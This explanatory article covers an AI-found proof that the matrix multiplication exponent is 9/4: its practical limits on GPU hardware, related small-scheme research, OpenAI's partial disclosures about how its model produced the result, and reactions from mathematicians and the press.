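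OpenAI had already disproved the better-known Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26 with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps. For every fixed ε > 0, this is fewer than 2^(εn) steps once n is large enough. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many lower bounds based on the disproved hypothesis still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990.

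## Will this make computers or AI systems faster?

The proof that ω = 9/4 does not speed up any matrix product that people compute today. The known algorithms with exponents near 9/4 save time only on matrices too large for any real computer. The lower bound is far below the number of multiplications that practical methods use. Programs for real hardware use the schoolbook method or, in some recent experiments, a few levels of a scheme like Strassen's.

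### How large the matrices would have to be

Pass's "galactic" algorithm repeats one fixed identity for v×v matrices, so it saves nothing on matrices with fewer than v rows. We can estimate v from the proof. The identity comes from packings that turn u = c^(2d) polynomial products into w results, where w is about (c+2)^(2d)/(d+1), and v is larger than w².

Suppose we only want to beat Strassen's exponent, 2.807. By the counts in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, c and d must then satisfy

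64 · (1 + 3/(c−1))^(6d) < (w/u)^(2 · 2.807).

The smallest possible w is about 10^110, which occurs at c = 4 and d = 72, where the polynomials have 144 variables. v then exceeds 10^220, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Exponents closer to 9/4 require even larger blocks. This estimate applies to Pass's construction as he wrote it, and a construction with smaller blocks may exist.

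### Moving the numbers

Most large matrix products in AI run on graphics processors (GPUs), which contain special units for multiplying small, dense blocks of numbers. These units are so fast that memory often can't supply data quickly enough to keep them busy. Nvidia's H20, for example, can perform 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but its memory delivers only about 2 trillion such numbers per second. The units are idle part of the time unless the program performs about 74 operations for every number it moves to or from memory.

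The schoolbook method does this easily for large square matrices. With n = 4096, it performs about 2,700 operations per number. But when a language model writes one word at a time for a single user, it multiplies a matrix by a vector, which takes only about two operations per number. A method that saves multiplications cannot help there, because the time goes to moving the numbers from memory.

Strassen's scheme does less arithmetic but moves more data, because the program has to form and store sums of blocks. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when this saves time. For square matrices, one level of Strassen saves n³/4 operations and moves 6.5n² numbers to form the sums and write the result, which is n/26 operations saved per number moved. On the H20, this ratio has to be greater than 74 for Strassen to be worthwhile, so n has to be above roughly 1,900. But according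 to *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025), one level of Strassen needs fewer operations than the schoolbook method even at n = 16.

Moving data also takes electricity. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, scattered memory access pushed the H20 to its power limit, and the chip's clock slowed from 1.80 to 1.61 gigahertz. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) describes a schoolbook program for Nvidia's B200 that reduces traffic between the two halves of the chip and repeated reads from its cache. The program does the same number of multiplications as Nvidia's library but runs about 5 percent faster, which is a large gain over such well-tuned software.

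### Rounding errors

AI systems increasingly use 8-bit numbers, which are faster to multiply and take less memory. The hardware often also keeps few digits when it adds up the products. Nvidia's Hopper chips keep only about 13 or 14 binary digits after the point for FP8, a common 8-bit format, as *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) notes. The AI model DeepSeek-V3 therefore moves its partial sums to more precise storage after every 128 entries.

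Strassen's scheme is more sensitive to rounding because it relies on cancellation. In C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅, for example, the two copies of A₁₁B₂₂ should cancel, but they cancel only approximately if the program first rounds B₁₂ − B₂₂ and A₁₁ + A₁₂ to 8 bits.

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8*, calculated how much error this adds in a simple statistical model of rounding. The typical error of Strassen's original scheme is twice that of the schoolbook method, and every other scheme with seven products has at least 5/3 times the schoolbook error. The factor applies again at each level of recursion, so the 12 levels of a full recursion at n = 4096 would multiply the error by 4,096 for Strassen's scheme and by about 460 for the best alternative. Practical programs therefore stop after one or two levels.

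In a language model, rounding can also mix up text that should stay separate. Each row of the input matrix belongs to one token, a word or piece of a word, and Strassen's scheme adds rows from different parts of the text. If rounding leaves the cancellation incomplete, a trace of a later token remains in the output for an earlier one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this with three 8-bit programs whose overall accuracy was close to normal, and a variant of one of them. On one multiple-choice test, changing only text that should not have influenced the answer altered between 4 and 10 percent of the answers. When the model processed two requests together, changing one request altered the answer to the other in 40 to 52 percent of cases.

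Whole numbers avoid the problem because adding them involves no rounding. The same team restricted the 8-bit codes to the range from −63 to 63. One level of Strassen adds at most two codes, so every sum lies between −126 and 126 and fits into 8 bits. The result is bit-for-bit identical to what the schoolbook method gives with the same codes.

### Measured speed-ups

One level of Strassen takes at best 7/8, or 87.5 percent, of the schoolbook time. On the H20, the whole-number version takes 89 to 92 percent. Two levels take 81 to 86 percent, where the ideal is 77 percent. These results required careful programming. The team's first one-level version took two to three times as long as the schoolbook method, and its first two-level version took 28 times as long.

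The gain is smaller for a complete system, because a language model does more than multiply matrices. In SGLang, software that runs language models for many users, the one-level version processed 1.2 to 5.6 percent more tokens per second than the standard 8-bit version.

Zhu and colleagues report larger gains with FalconGEMM, which chooses among many small schemes and uses the schoolbook method when it predicts that none of them would be faster. Across 960 matrix shapes from three AI models, it was on average 7.6 to 17.9 percent faster than the best standard library, depending on the processor and number format. It also sped up prefill, the stage in which a model processes its whole prompt at once, by 11 to 18 percent. However, *Beyond Accuracy* found that unrelated text can change answers in some programs, including FalconGEMM's 8-bit version.

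Custom chips can use the saving to do the same job with less hardware, rather than to finish it sooner. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* describes circuits that do this by building in Strassen's scheme.

### How much room the lower bound leaves

The size n = 4096 is realistic, since it is the width of many layers in language models with about 8 billion parameters. These are the numbers of multiplications for two 4096×4096 matrices:

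| Method or bound | Multiplications | Schoolbook count divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method | 2³⁶, or 68.7 billion | 1 |
| One level of Strassen | 60.1 billion | 1.14 |
| Strassen's scheme, all 12 levels | 7¹², or 13.8 billion | 5 |
| Proved minimum for bilinear schemes | 2²⁷, or 134 million | 512 |
| Proved minimum for all circuits | 2²⁶, or 67 million | 1,024 |

The last row is the bound n^(9/4)/2, which also counts divisions. It is 1,024 times smaller than the count for the schoolbook method and about 200 times smaller than the count for Strassen's full recursion. Nobody knows how close to the bound an algorithm can get at this size.

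On today's hardware, memory transfers would limit the speedup long before the theorem did. At the H20's peak speed, the schoolbook arithmetic for multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 0.93 milliseconds, while reading the matrices and writing the result takes about 0.025 milliseconds. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the whole operation would be only about 37 times faster.

### The search for small schemes

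FalconGEMM uses schemes from a separate line of research, which looks for the fewest multiplications needed to multiply matrices of small fixed sizes. We can learn little about these sizes from ω = 9/4. For 4×4 matrices, it implies only that a bilinear scheme needs at least 23 multiplications.

For 4×4 matrices, two levels of Strassen's algorithm take 49 multiplications. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found one with 48 for complex numbers, and Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon adapted it to use only ordinary fractions. Applying a 48-multiplication scheme repeatedly to blocks gives an exponent of about 2.792, slightly lower than Strassen's.

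In 1976, Julian Laderman found a scheme for multiplying 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications. Nobody has found one with fewer that still works when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. A scheme with 21 multiplications exists, but *Lower Bound of 22 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over Z* (Rudich and Rousseau, 2026) points out that it cannot be applied recursively. It relies on xy = yx, which need not hold when x and y are matrices.

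The best lower bound for 3×3 matrices had been 19 since 2003, but it rose quickly in 2026 for arithmetic modulo 2. Wang proved a bound of 20 in March and 21 in September (*A Lower Bound of 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over F2*, 2026). Rudich and Rousseau then reached 22. In October, Tomar proved that Laderman's 23 is the minimum modulo 2 (*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, 2026).

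Tomar's proof rules out 22 multiplications by a large computer search:

1. Each of the 22 products would use some combination of the entries of A. Modulo 2, every entry is either in the combination or not, so there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible combinations.
2. Restrict A so that some of these combinations become zero. The products that use them disappear, and the others must still solve the restricted problem. A lower bound for that problem therefore limits how many of the 22 combinations can vanish together.
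3. List all sets of 22 combinations that respect these limits, counting sets only once if a symmetry turns one into the other. After some further conditions, 75,327,600 sets remain.
4. For each set, search for matching combinations of the entries of B and the outputs. The search finds none, and Lean has checked the result.

A 3×3 scheme with whole-number coefficients still works when its coefficients are reduced modulo 2, so it also needs at least 23 multiplications. Applying a 23-multiplication scheme repeatedly to blocks gives an exponent of 2.854, so no 3×3 scheme of this kind can achieve a lower exponent than Strassen's.

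This argument doesn't apply to schemes with fractions such as 1/2, because division by 2 is impossible modulo 2, so 21 or 22 multiplications may still be enough for them. A scheme with 21 would give an exponent of 2.771. Researchers also look for schemes with the same number of multiplications but fewer additions. For 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications, they have reduced the additions from 98 in Laderman's original scheme to 55, as *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* reports.

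### What this means for AI training

The speed-ups above are for running AI models and do not carry over directly to training. A model's weights stay fixed while it answers questions, so FalconGEMM can compute the sums of weight blocks in advance. During training the weights change at every step, so FalconGEMM would have to recompute these sums each time. Each layer also needs three matrix products per training step instead of one, because two more are needed to work out how to adjust the model.

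In the long run, ω = 9/4 limits how much computation an algorithm can save on these products as models grow. Take a layer with n×n weights that processes n tokens at once. The schoolbook method uses one multiplication for each weight and each token. The new lower bound implies that no exact method can reduce this number by more than a factor of 2n^(3/4), which is 1,024 for n = 4096 and about 2,900 for n = 16,384. Even with the best possible algorithms, doubling both the layer's width and the number of tokens would multiply the work by about 4.76.

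Training does not require exact products, however. The lower bound covers exact methods and approximations whose error can be made arbitrarily small, but not methods that accept a fixed amount of error, as training with 8-bit numbers already does. It also does not apply to models that use only some of their weights for each token, or to layers whose weight matrices have a special structure that lets them be multiplied in fewer operations.

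## What is known about how the model found the proof?

OpenAI has published some details of how its unreleased model produced the mathematical results of October 2026, including the upper bound ω ≤ 9/4. It has said very little about the lower bound of November 24, and has not disclosed the prompt, the computing time, or what people contributed to that proof.

### The release of October 6

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in its GitHub repository. They came out of testing its models. OpenAI's August statement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, explains that the company tries its models on open research problems while it is still developing them.

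OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

OpenAI published a result for roughly 9 percent of the problems. This is only a rough success rate, because some results are partial progress and some answer a different question from the one in the prompt. For example, Xie reports that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about the limits of approximation, began as a subgoal of another problem.

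OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot, or about 1,100 hours for all 372 results. This average gives little information about any particular proof. If one result had taken 300 hours, it would have raised the average by less than one hour.

OpenAI also released ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Xie used one to follow the model's work on a conjecture of Paul Erdős about sums of reciprocals. The first part of the attempt did not complete a proof, and the summary contains an unresolved concern that the argument was circular. The central idea of the final proof appears only in the second part, where the model used it to fix a calculation in which losses built up from step to step. Xie's entry on matrix multiplication mentions no such summary and offers no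 similar account of how the model arrived at 9/4.

On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Maier points out that none of the three had a Lean proof. The October 2 manuscript on matrix multiplication did have one.

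### The order of the matrix manuscripts

The manuscript proving ω ≤ 9/4 is dated October 2, eight days after two others, one with the bound 2.258 and one on "staggered extraction". The model may have done the work earlier.

The October proof uses longer versions of the polynomial products behind the bound 2.258, so it probably grew out of that work. But OpenAI has not said whether the model was given the September manuscripts. The statement that most results took one prompt doesn't settle this, because a single prompt can include earlier papers.

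The lower bound came 53 days after the date on the October manuscript. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026) that it was one of nine manuscripts OpenAI added on November 24, which brought the collection to 730 manuscripts in 375 groups. The companion papers for the theorem on lists came out the same day, as did the paper on the Fourier transform, which Aaronson and his guests noticed later that evening. Aaronson remarked that OpenAI and Anthropic no longer bothered with press releases and just uploaded papers.

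On November 25, the repository still listed the October figures of about 4,000 problems and three hours per result, so we can learn almost nothing from them about the nine new manuscripts.

The Fourier transform paper has a similar history. OpenAI's October release slightly improved the upper bound for that problem too, and the November manuscript improved it much further and proved a matching lower bound. OpenAI may have returned to questions it had only partly answered in October, or it may have given a stronger model the same list again, but it has confirmed neither.

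### What OpenAI disclosed about earlier results

OpenAI disclosed more about some of its earlier mathematics. It said that for the ten results it announced in August, the text an internal version of Astra processed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the public price of its Sol model. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model, which produced Lean proofs afterwards. The blogger thezvi quotes this statement in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

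In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow can break down in finite time. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that about 10,000 agents worked in parallel, using a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's account in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents reached the solution after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean proof.

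The next table compares these disclosures with those of October and November:

| Release | Model | How the work was done | Computing | Who wrote the Lean code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, ten results | Internal version of Astra | People and the model wrote the manuscripts | About $2,000 in total to find the solutions | The same model |
| September 8, Navier–Stokes | Internal, more capable than GPT-6 Astra | About 10,000 agents in parallel | About 88 hours | GPT-6 Astra, in 17 hours |
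| October 6, 722 manuscripts | "Internal frontier model" | Mostly one agent with one prompt | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result on average | Not stated in the announcement |
| November 24, nine manuscripts | Unreleased internal model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

In the October announcement, the words "internal frontier model" link to the September announcement, so the two announcements probably refer to the same model. The November proof may have come from that model or a later version.

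A machine almost certainly wrote most of the Lean code for ω = 9/4. The code has more than 250,000 lines and was released with the manuscript, and OpenAI's models had written the Lean proofs in August and September. Nobody outside the company knows whether the model wrote the code after finding the proof or used Lean to test ideas during the search.

There is also little evidence about how much people edited the manuscripts. OpenAI describes them as mainly the model's work, so people may have contributed something. Faisal writes that nobody at OpenAI noticed that the November manuscript implies a new lower bound for Boolean circuits. If so, the people who released it had probably not studied it closely, but OpenAI has not commented.

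OpenAI says it is working to release the October model responsibly. Until it does, outsiders can check the proofs but cannot repeat the experiment, for instance to see how often the same prompt leads to a proof.

### Which ideas in the upper bound were new

Xie's survey *What the Machine Invented* examines 38 of the 372 groups of manuscripts and tries to separate new ideas from known ones. Xie had an AI system read each group separately. It usually picked out up to three ideas, followed each through the proof and compared it with earlier literature. Each idea then received one of four grades:

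- **New:** the search found no precedent, even if the parts are classical.
- **New combination:** the parts are known, but nobody seems to have put them together or applied them in this way.
- **Incremental:** the idea refines or varies a known technique.
- **Unclear:** the evidence does not allow a decision.

The survey's overall verdict on matrix multiplication is "new as a proof of an ω bound". The main new idea is the step that separates products with a shared factor, together with the resulting inequality for spectral points.

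OpenAI's version of this step combines two old tools. The first, a discrete Fourier transform of the kind Cohn and Umans used for matrix multiplication, cancels most of the unwanted terms. Each remaining term pairs copy g of the shared input with problem h. The second tool, Strassen's degeneration, gives that term the factor ε^((g−h)²). As ε goes to 0, only the terms with g = h remain, so each problem has its own copy of the input.

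The method of types, a standard way of counting long sequences by the proportions of their symbols, then gives the inequality. Xie's search found no earlier work that combined these tools in this way. One could also call this a new combination by the survey's own definitions, and the top two grades are hard to tell apart.

The rest of the proof draws more on earlier work. It finds inequalities that every spectral point must satisfy and uses them to bound ω. Xie says the template for this is the "Strassen calculus" that Alman and Li published earlier in 2026. They applied it only to tensors related to the small Coppersmith–Winograd tensor. OpenAI's manuscript applies the approach to products of long polynomials and does not cite Alman and Li. An appendix uses a fixed-point theorem to reprove the part of Strassen's duality theorem that the argument needs. Xie rates this new proof as incremental.

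We cannot tell from the missing citation whether the model knew Alman and Li's work or found the same approach independently. The answer is clearer for at least one other manuscript, on the Vlasov–Maxwell equations, which describe charged particles. It uses an idea related to work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The model's reasoning summary cites them six times, but the manuscript never does. OpenAI has promised better citations in future releases.

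In September, a dispute arose over what the models are trained on. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had used OpenAI's Codex in his work related to the Navier–Stokes problem. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions. By his account, which Willison quotes, the company told him that the model did not look up user data, but the company did not answer his question about training.

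Xie's verdicts are provisional because they depend on what an AI system found in the literature, and nobody has independently confirmed them. A second review corrected mathematical statements but did not repeat all the searches. However, Li's separate analysis in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* supports the main finding, because Li also attributes the advance to a better way of handling parts that share a leg.

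Xie's survey dates from October, so it covers only the upper bound. Tracing the ideas behind the lower bound will be harder, because that proof is 111 pages long, compared with 13 for the upper bound, and depends on other new manuscripts.

### How AlphaEvolve worked on the same problem

AlphaEvolve, which helped set the August record of 2.371177, had a much narrower task. Dupont and colleagues kept the existing human theory and used AlphaEvolve only to improve the program that searched for good settings of the theory's parameters.

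This task gives constant feedback because each new version of the program produces a bound, and even a slightly lower bound is progress. A proof has no such score, and an argument with one wrong sign may prove nothing, as with the three withdrawn manuscripts. OpenAI has not said what feedback, if any, its model received while it worked on the matrix proofs.

The researchers also measured AlphaEvolve's contribution at about 40 percent of the August improvement. OpenAI's September and October manuscripts together lowered the bound by about 0.121, nearly 750 times the August improvement. But we cannot tell how much of this came from the model and how much from the people who chose the problems and wrote the prompts, because OpenAI has not described their part in enough detail.

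The human framework also limited what AlphaEvolve could find. Its search used only one tensor, so it could not have reached 9/4, and it could not have proved a lower bound on ω with any choice of parameters. OpenAI's model could change both the tensor and the method of proof, and in November it proved a different kind of statement.

Other researchers' use of AI fell between these two. Codex supplied one step of Pass's explicit algorithm and all of Uznański's note on rectangular matrices. The note builds on OpenAI's October manuscript, so it shows that a publicly available model could extend the idea within days of its release, but not that such a model could have found the idea itself.

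## How did mathematicians and the press respond?

Specialists responded to OpenAI's October upper bound mainly by rewriting its proof, and within five weeks they had shortened the core of the 13-page argument to about a page. The proof of the November 24 lower bound is harder to understand. Researchers began using the bound within days, but as of November 30 Maier knew of no specialist who had publicly assessed the proof.

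### Rewriting the October proof

Expositions soon followed the repaired proofs of October 7. Shpilka published one in the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online archive of research reports, and Doğan and colleagues published another on November 9. These authors all treat the bound as a theorem. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass calls it a "recent breakthrough". Amanov and colleagues describe their paper as an exposition of OpenAI's proof, although they prove more than OpenAI did.

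Rewriting the proof showed that it doesn't need the complex roots of unity, spectral points or fixed-point theorem that OpenAI's version used. In *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, Li remarks that even fractions are unnecessary. Interpolation normally divides by the differences between its points, but an approximate scheme with whole-number coefficients can replace it. The bound 9/4 then also holds for matrix multiplication schemes with whole-number coefficients.

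Number theorists also simplified another proof from the October release, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. OpenAI had proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. If they did, prime numbers would behave very differently from what mathematicians expect. Ben Green of the University of Oxford found a simpler proof in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, reduced it to three pages. Mathematicians used to race to be first, but according to the column, a new competition is emerging for the shortest and simplest proof.

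### Reactions to the lower bound

Scott Aaronson saw the new manuscript on November 24 with friends and colleagues he had over for dinner, and he posted about it the next day. He was shocked that the exponent is finally known and that it is a rational number. Earlier bounds, such as 2.371177, came from large numerical searches and gave little reason to expect a simple fraction. He was even more shocked that an AI could prove any lower bound above 2.

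Aaronson also says he now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct "barring information to the contrary", even before anyone has understood it, because both companies have repeatedly backed up their announcements with Lean proofs. He is impatient with critics who seize on small differences between a manuscript and its Lean version. The matrix manuscript has such a difference in how it treats division, but the difference does not affect the exponent.

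The assumption is safest for results that come with Lean code, which the three manuscripts withdrawn in October lacked. In *On mass-produced math*, published four days after that release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) also counted 14 proofs that had needed repairs, and they considered such repairs normal for research mathematics.

Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote on November 24 that he never thought he would see this kind of result in his lifetime. The Axios article *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes his remark. It doesn't name the result but calls it a breakthrough related to modern AI itself, so Bubeck probably meant the matrix theorem.

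Or Zamir, who noticed the circuit bound in the manuscript, called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated", according to Faisal, but was confident that the circuit bound is correct. Maier found the proof's structure clear but left the long geometric part for experts in algebraic complexity to judge.

Readers can use the manuscript's results without following that part, as Daniel Weis did for the circuit bound and Chen did for checking matrix products.

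Maier published an outline of the lower-bound proof on November 30. The outline explains how the contradiction arises but does not carry out the compression. A full exposition of the much shorter October proof appeared after 16 days.

### What the press reported

The first news reports came out on November 25, and several presented the theorem as a claim. One of the earliest, Techkoll's *OpenAI hävdar i ny preprint att matrismultiplikationens exponent är exakt 9/4* (2026), appeared in Sweden before eight in the morning. An AI system wrote it, and the site names a human reviewer. Its three sources are OpenAI's manuscript, the forum Hacker News and the news aggregator Techmeme, which passed on a post from X.

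Taiwan's Liberty Times wrote in *OpenAI宣稱解開半世紀數學難題！矩陣乘法指數確定為2.25* (2026) that the proof, if it holds, overturns the long-standing conjecture that the exponent can be lowered to 2. Seyfferth (2026) reported in German, in *OpenAI legt einen Beweis für eine Aufwandsgrenze beim Multiplizieren von Matrizen vor*, that OpenAI had presented a proof.

Two Chinese reports are also labelled as AI-generated. DoNews' *OpenAI宣布证明矩阵乘法指数ω精确等于9/4* (2026) gives one of the more exact statements of the theorem, that algorithms exist for every exponent above 9/4 and for none below it. *AI写篇论文就能顺手破世纪难题，这事到底靠谱不靠谱啊* (数码收藏夹, 2026) covers the circuit bound and predicts that models will increasingly do the long derivations while people choose the direction.

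Some of the coverage contains errors or misleading wording:

- **The exponent as a count of operations.** Faisal wrote on November 25 that, according to OpenAI, the answer is "exactly n^2.25". But the theorem gives only the exponent, not the number of operations.
- **The exponent as speed on a chip.** DoNews called ω crucial for machine learning and image processing, but programs in those fields mostly use the schoolbook method. The report does add that actual performance depends on constant factors and hardware. Seyfferth summarises the theorem by writing that multiplying matrices cannot go faster than with the exponent 9/4. This is true of how the number of operations grows, but a better chip can still multiply the same matrices in less time.
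- **The previous record.** Some accounts credit Dupont and colleagues' bound of 2.371177 to OpenAI. Even specialists can miss a recent record. Amanov and colleagues, writing in October, give the previous bound as 2.371339, which Dupont and colleagues had already beaten in August.
- **The number systems.** 自由時報 translates "field" with a word that usually means only number systems inside the complex numbers, which would leave out the integers modulo 2. Faisal writes "every number system", which is too broad, because the whole numbers are not a field.
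- **What OpenAI knew.** Faisal and 数码收藏夹 both state as a fact that nobody at OpenAI had noticed the circuit bound, which neither Zamir nor OpenAI has confirmed. Faisal also writes that OpenAI had not flagged the result anywhere in the paper, but this overlooks the manuscript's proposition about circuits.

The theorem also competed for attention with other results announced in November. On November 20, Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude's help. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic version of P ≠ NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) compares the two proofs and reports that Anthropic's lower bound is slightly stronger.

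OpenAI's November 24 papers included several major results besides the one on the Fourier transform. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator, lists a post by the mathematician Gil Kalai about some of them. These results disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the number of steps between corners of a high-dimensional solid, and settle a conjecture about sunflowers.

By November 28, the rumour that AI companies were holding back discoveries about encryption had become the bigger story. Aaronson had written that he was "virtually certain" of such discoveries but did not want them to overshadow the rest of what was happening. Basu and Sabin quoted the "virtually certain" remark and his feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. They did not mention matrix multiplication, the first topic of his post.

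Scientific American covered the theorem on December 1, a week after its release. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the article, mathematicians told the magazine that the algorithms are too impractical to use today and that the proof was not yet fully verified. The Lean proof covers the main theorem but not everything in the manuscript. New Scientist's December 4 article was about the circuit bound.

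### Knowing the answer and understanding it

The mathematician Terence Tao divides work on a proof into three stages: generating it, verifying it, and digesting it, which turns it into mathematical understanding. Panidapu argues in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that AI speeds up the first two because they have a clear objective, to find out whether a statement is true. Tao calls the third stage "subjective and human-paced", and it has hardly begun for the lower bound on ω.

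Tao has also criticized proofs that stop after the second stage. On the podcast Hard Fork in November, he called the AI proofs of large technology companies "toxic waste" and faulted them for a lack of understanding, according to AIAIAI.FYI. He does not oppose using AI in mathematics, and in the same conversation he predicted a "Big Math" in which teams of people and AI systems explore thousands of problems at once.

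The result is still useful even if nobody can explain why it is true. It refutes the asymptotic rank conjecture, for example, and researchers no longer need to search for an exponent below 9/4. Both benefits follow from the statement alone, which Lean has checked.

Once people understood the proof of the upper bound, they could use its argument to derive the explicit algorithms, the rectangular bounds and the operational barrier. These results did not come from the statement ω ≤ 9/4 alone. Nobody can yet analyze the proof of the lower bound as easily. Aaronson thinks it may take years to understand the solutions that AI is now producing.

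Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, made a similar point about the October release. He knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, and thought that anyone who dwells on this misunderstands how mathematics progresses. But he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 solutions could do new things with them, some of them practical. He saw this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless one is happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

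Mathematicians already share some of that work with AI. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote one of the new proofs about Landau–Siegel zeros, told Quanta Magazine that he generally does not read AI papers himself. He asks an AI to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper. AI can therefore speed up the third stage too, although Kerr still has to work through the argument to understand it.

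Zamir also took the circuit bound as evidence that people are still needed, at least for now, to decide which questions and ideas matter. In his view, the model completed its task but missed the importance of something it had proved along the way. The proposition about circuits weakens this evidence, because it shows that the model at least made the connection.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release on grounds that had little to do with understanding, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. He added that the group does not speak for all mathematicians, but he agrees that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better.

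Some researchers feel a personal loss. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who is 64, had spent decades trying to prove that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. He told Quanta Magazine that seeing the proof was "quite emotional", because "it's what I really tried to do". Younger mathematicians face a practical problem, since they often have to submit a research plan when they apply for jobs and promotions. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard concluded in a report that research is changing too fast for such plans, and that departments might accept applications that leave out future research.
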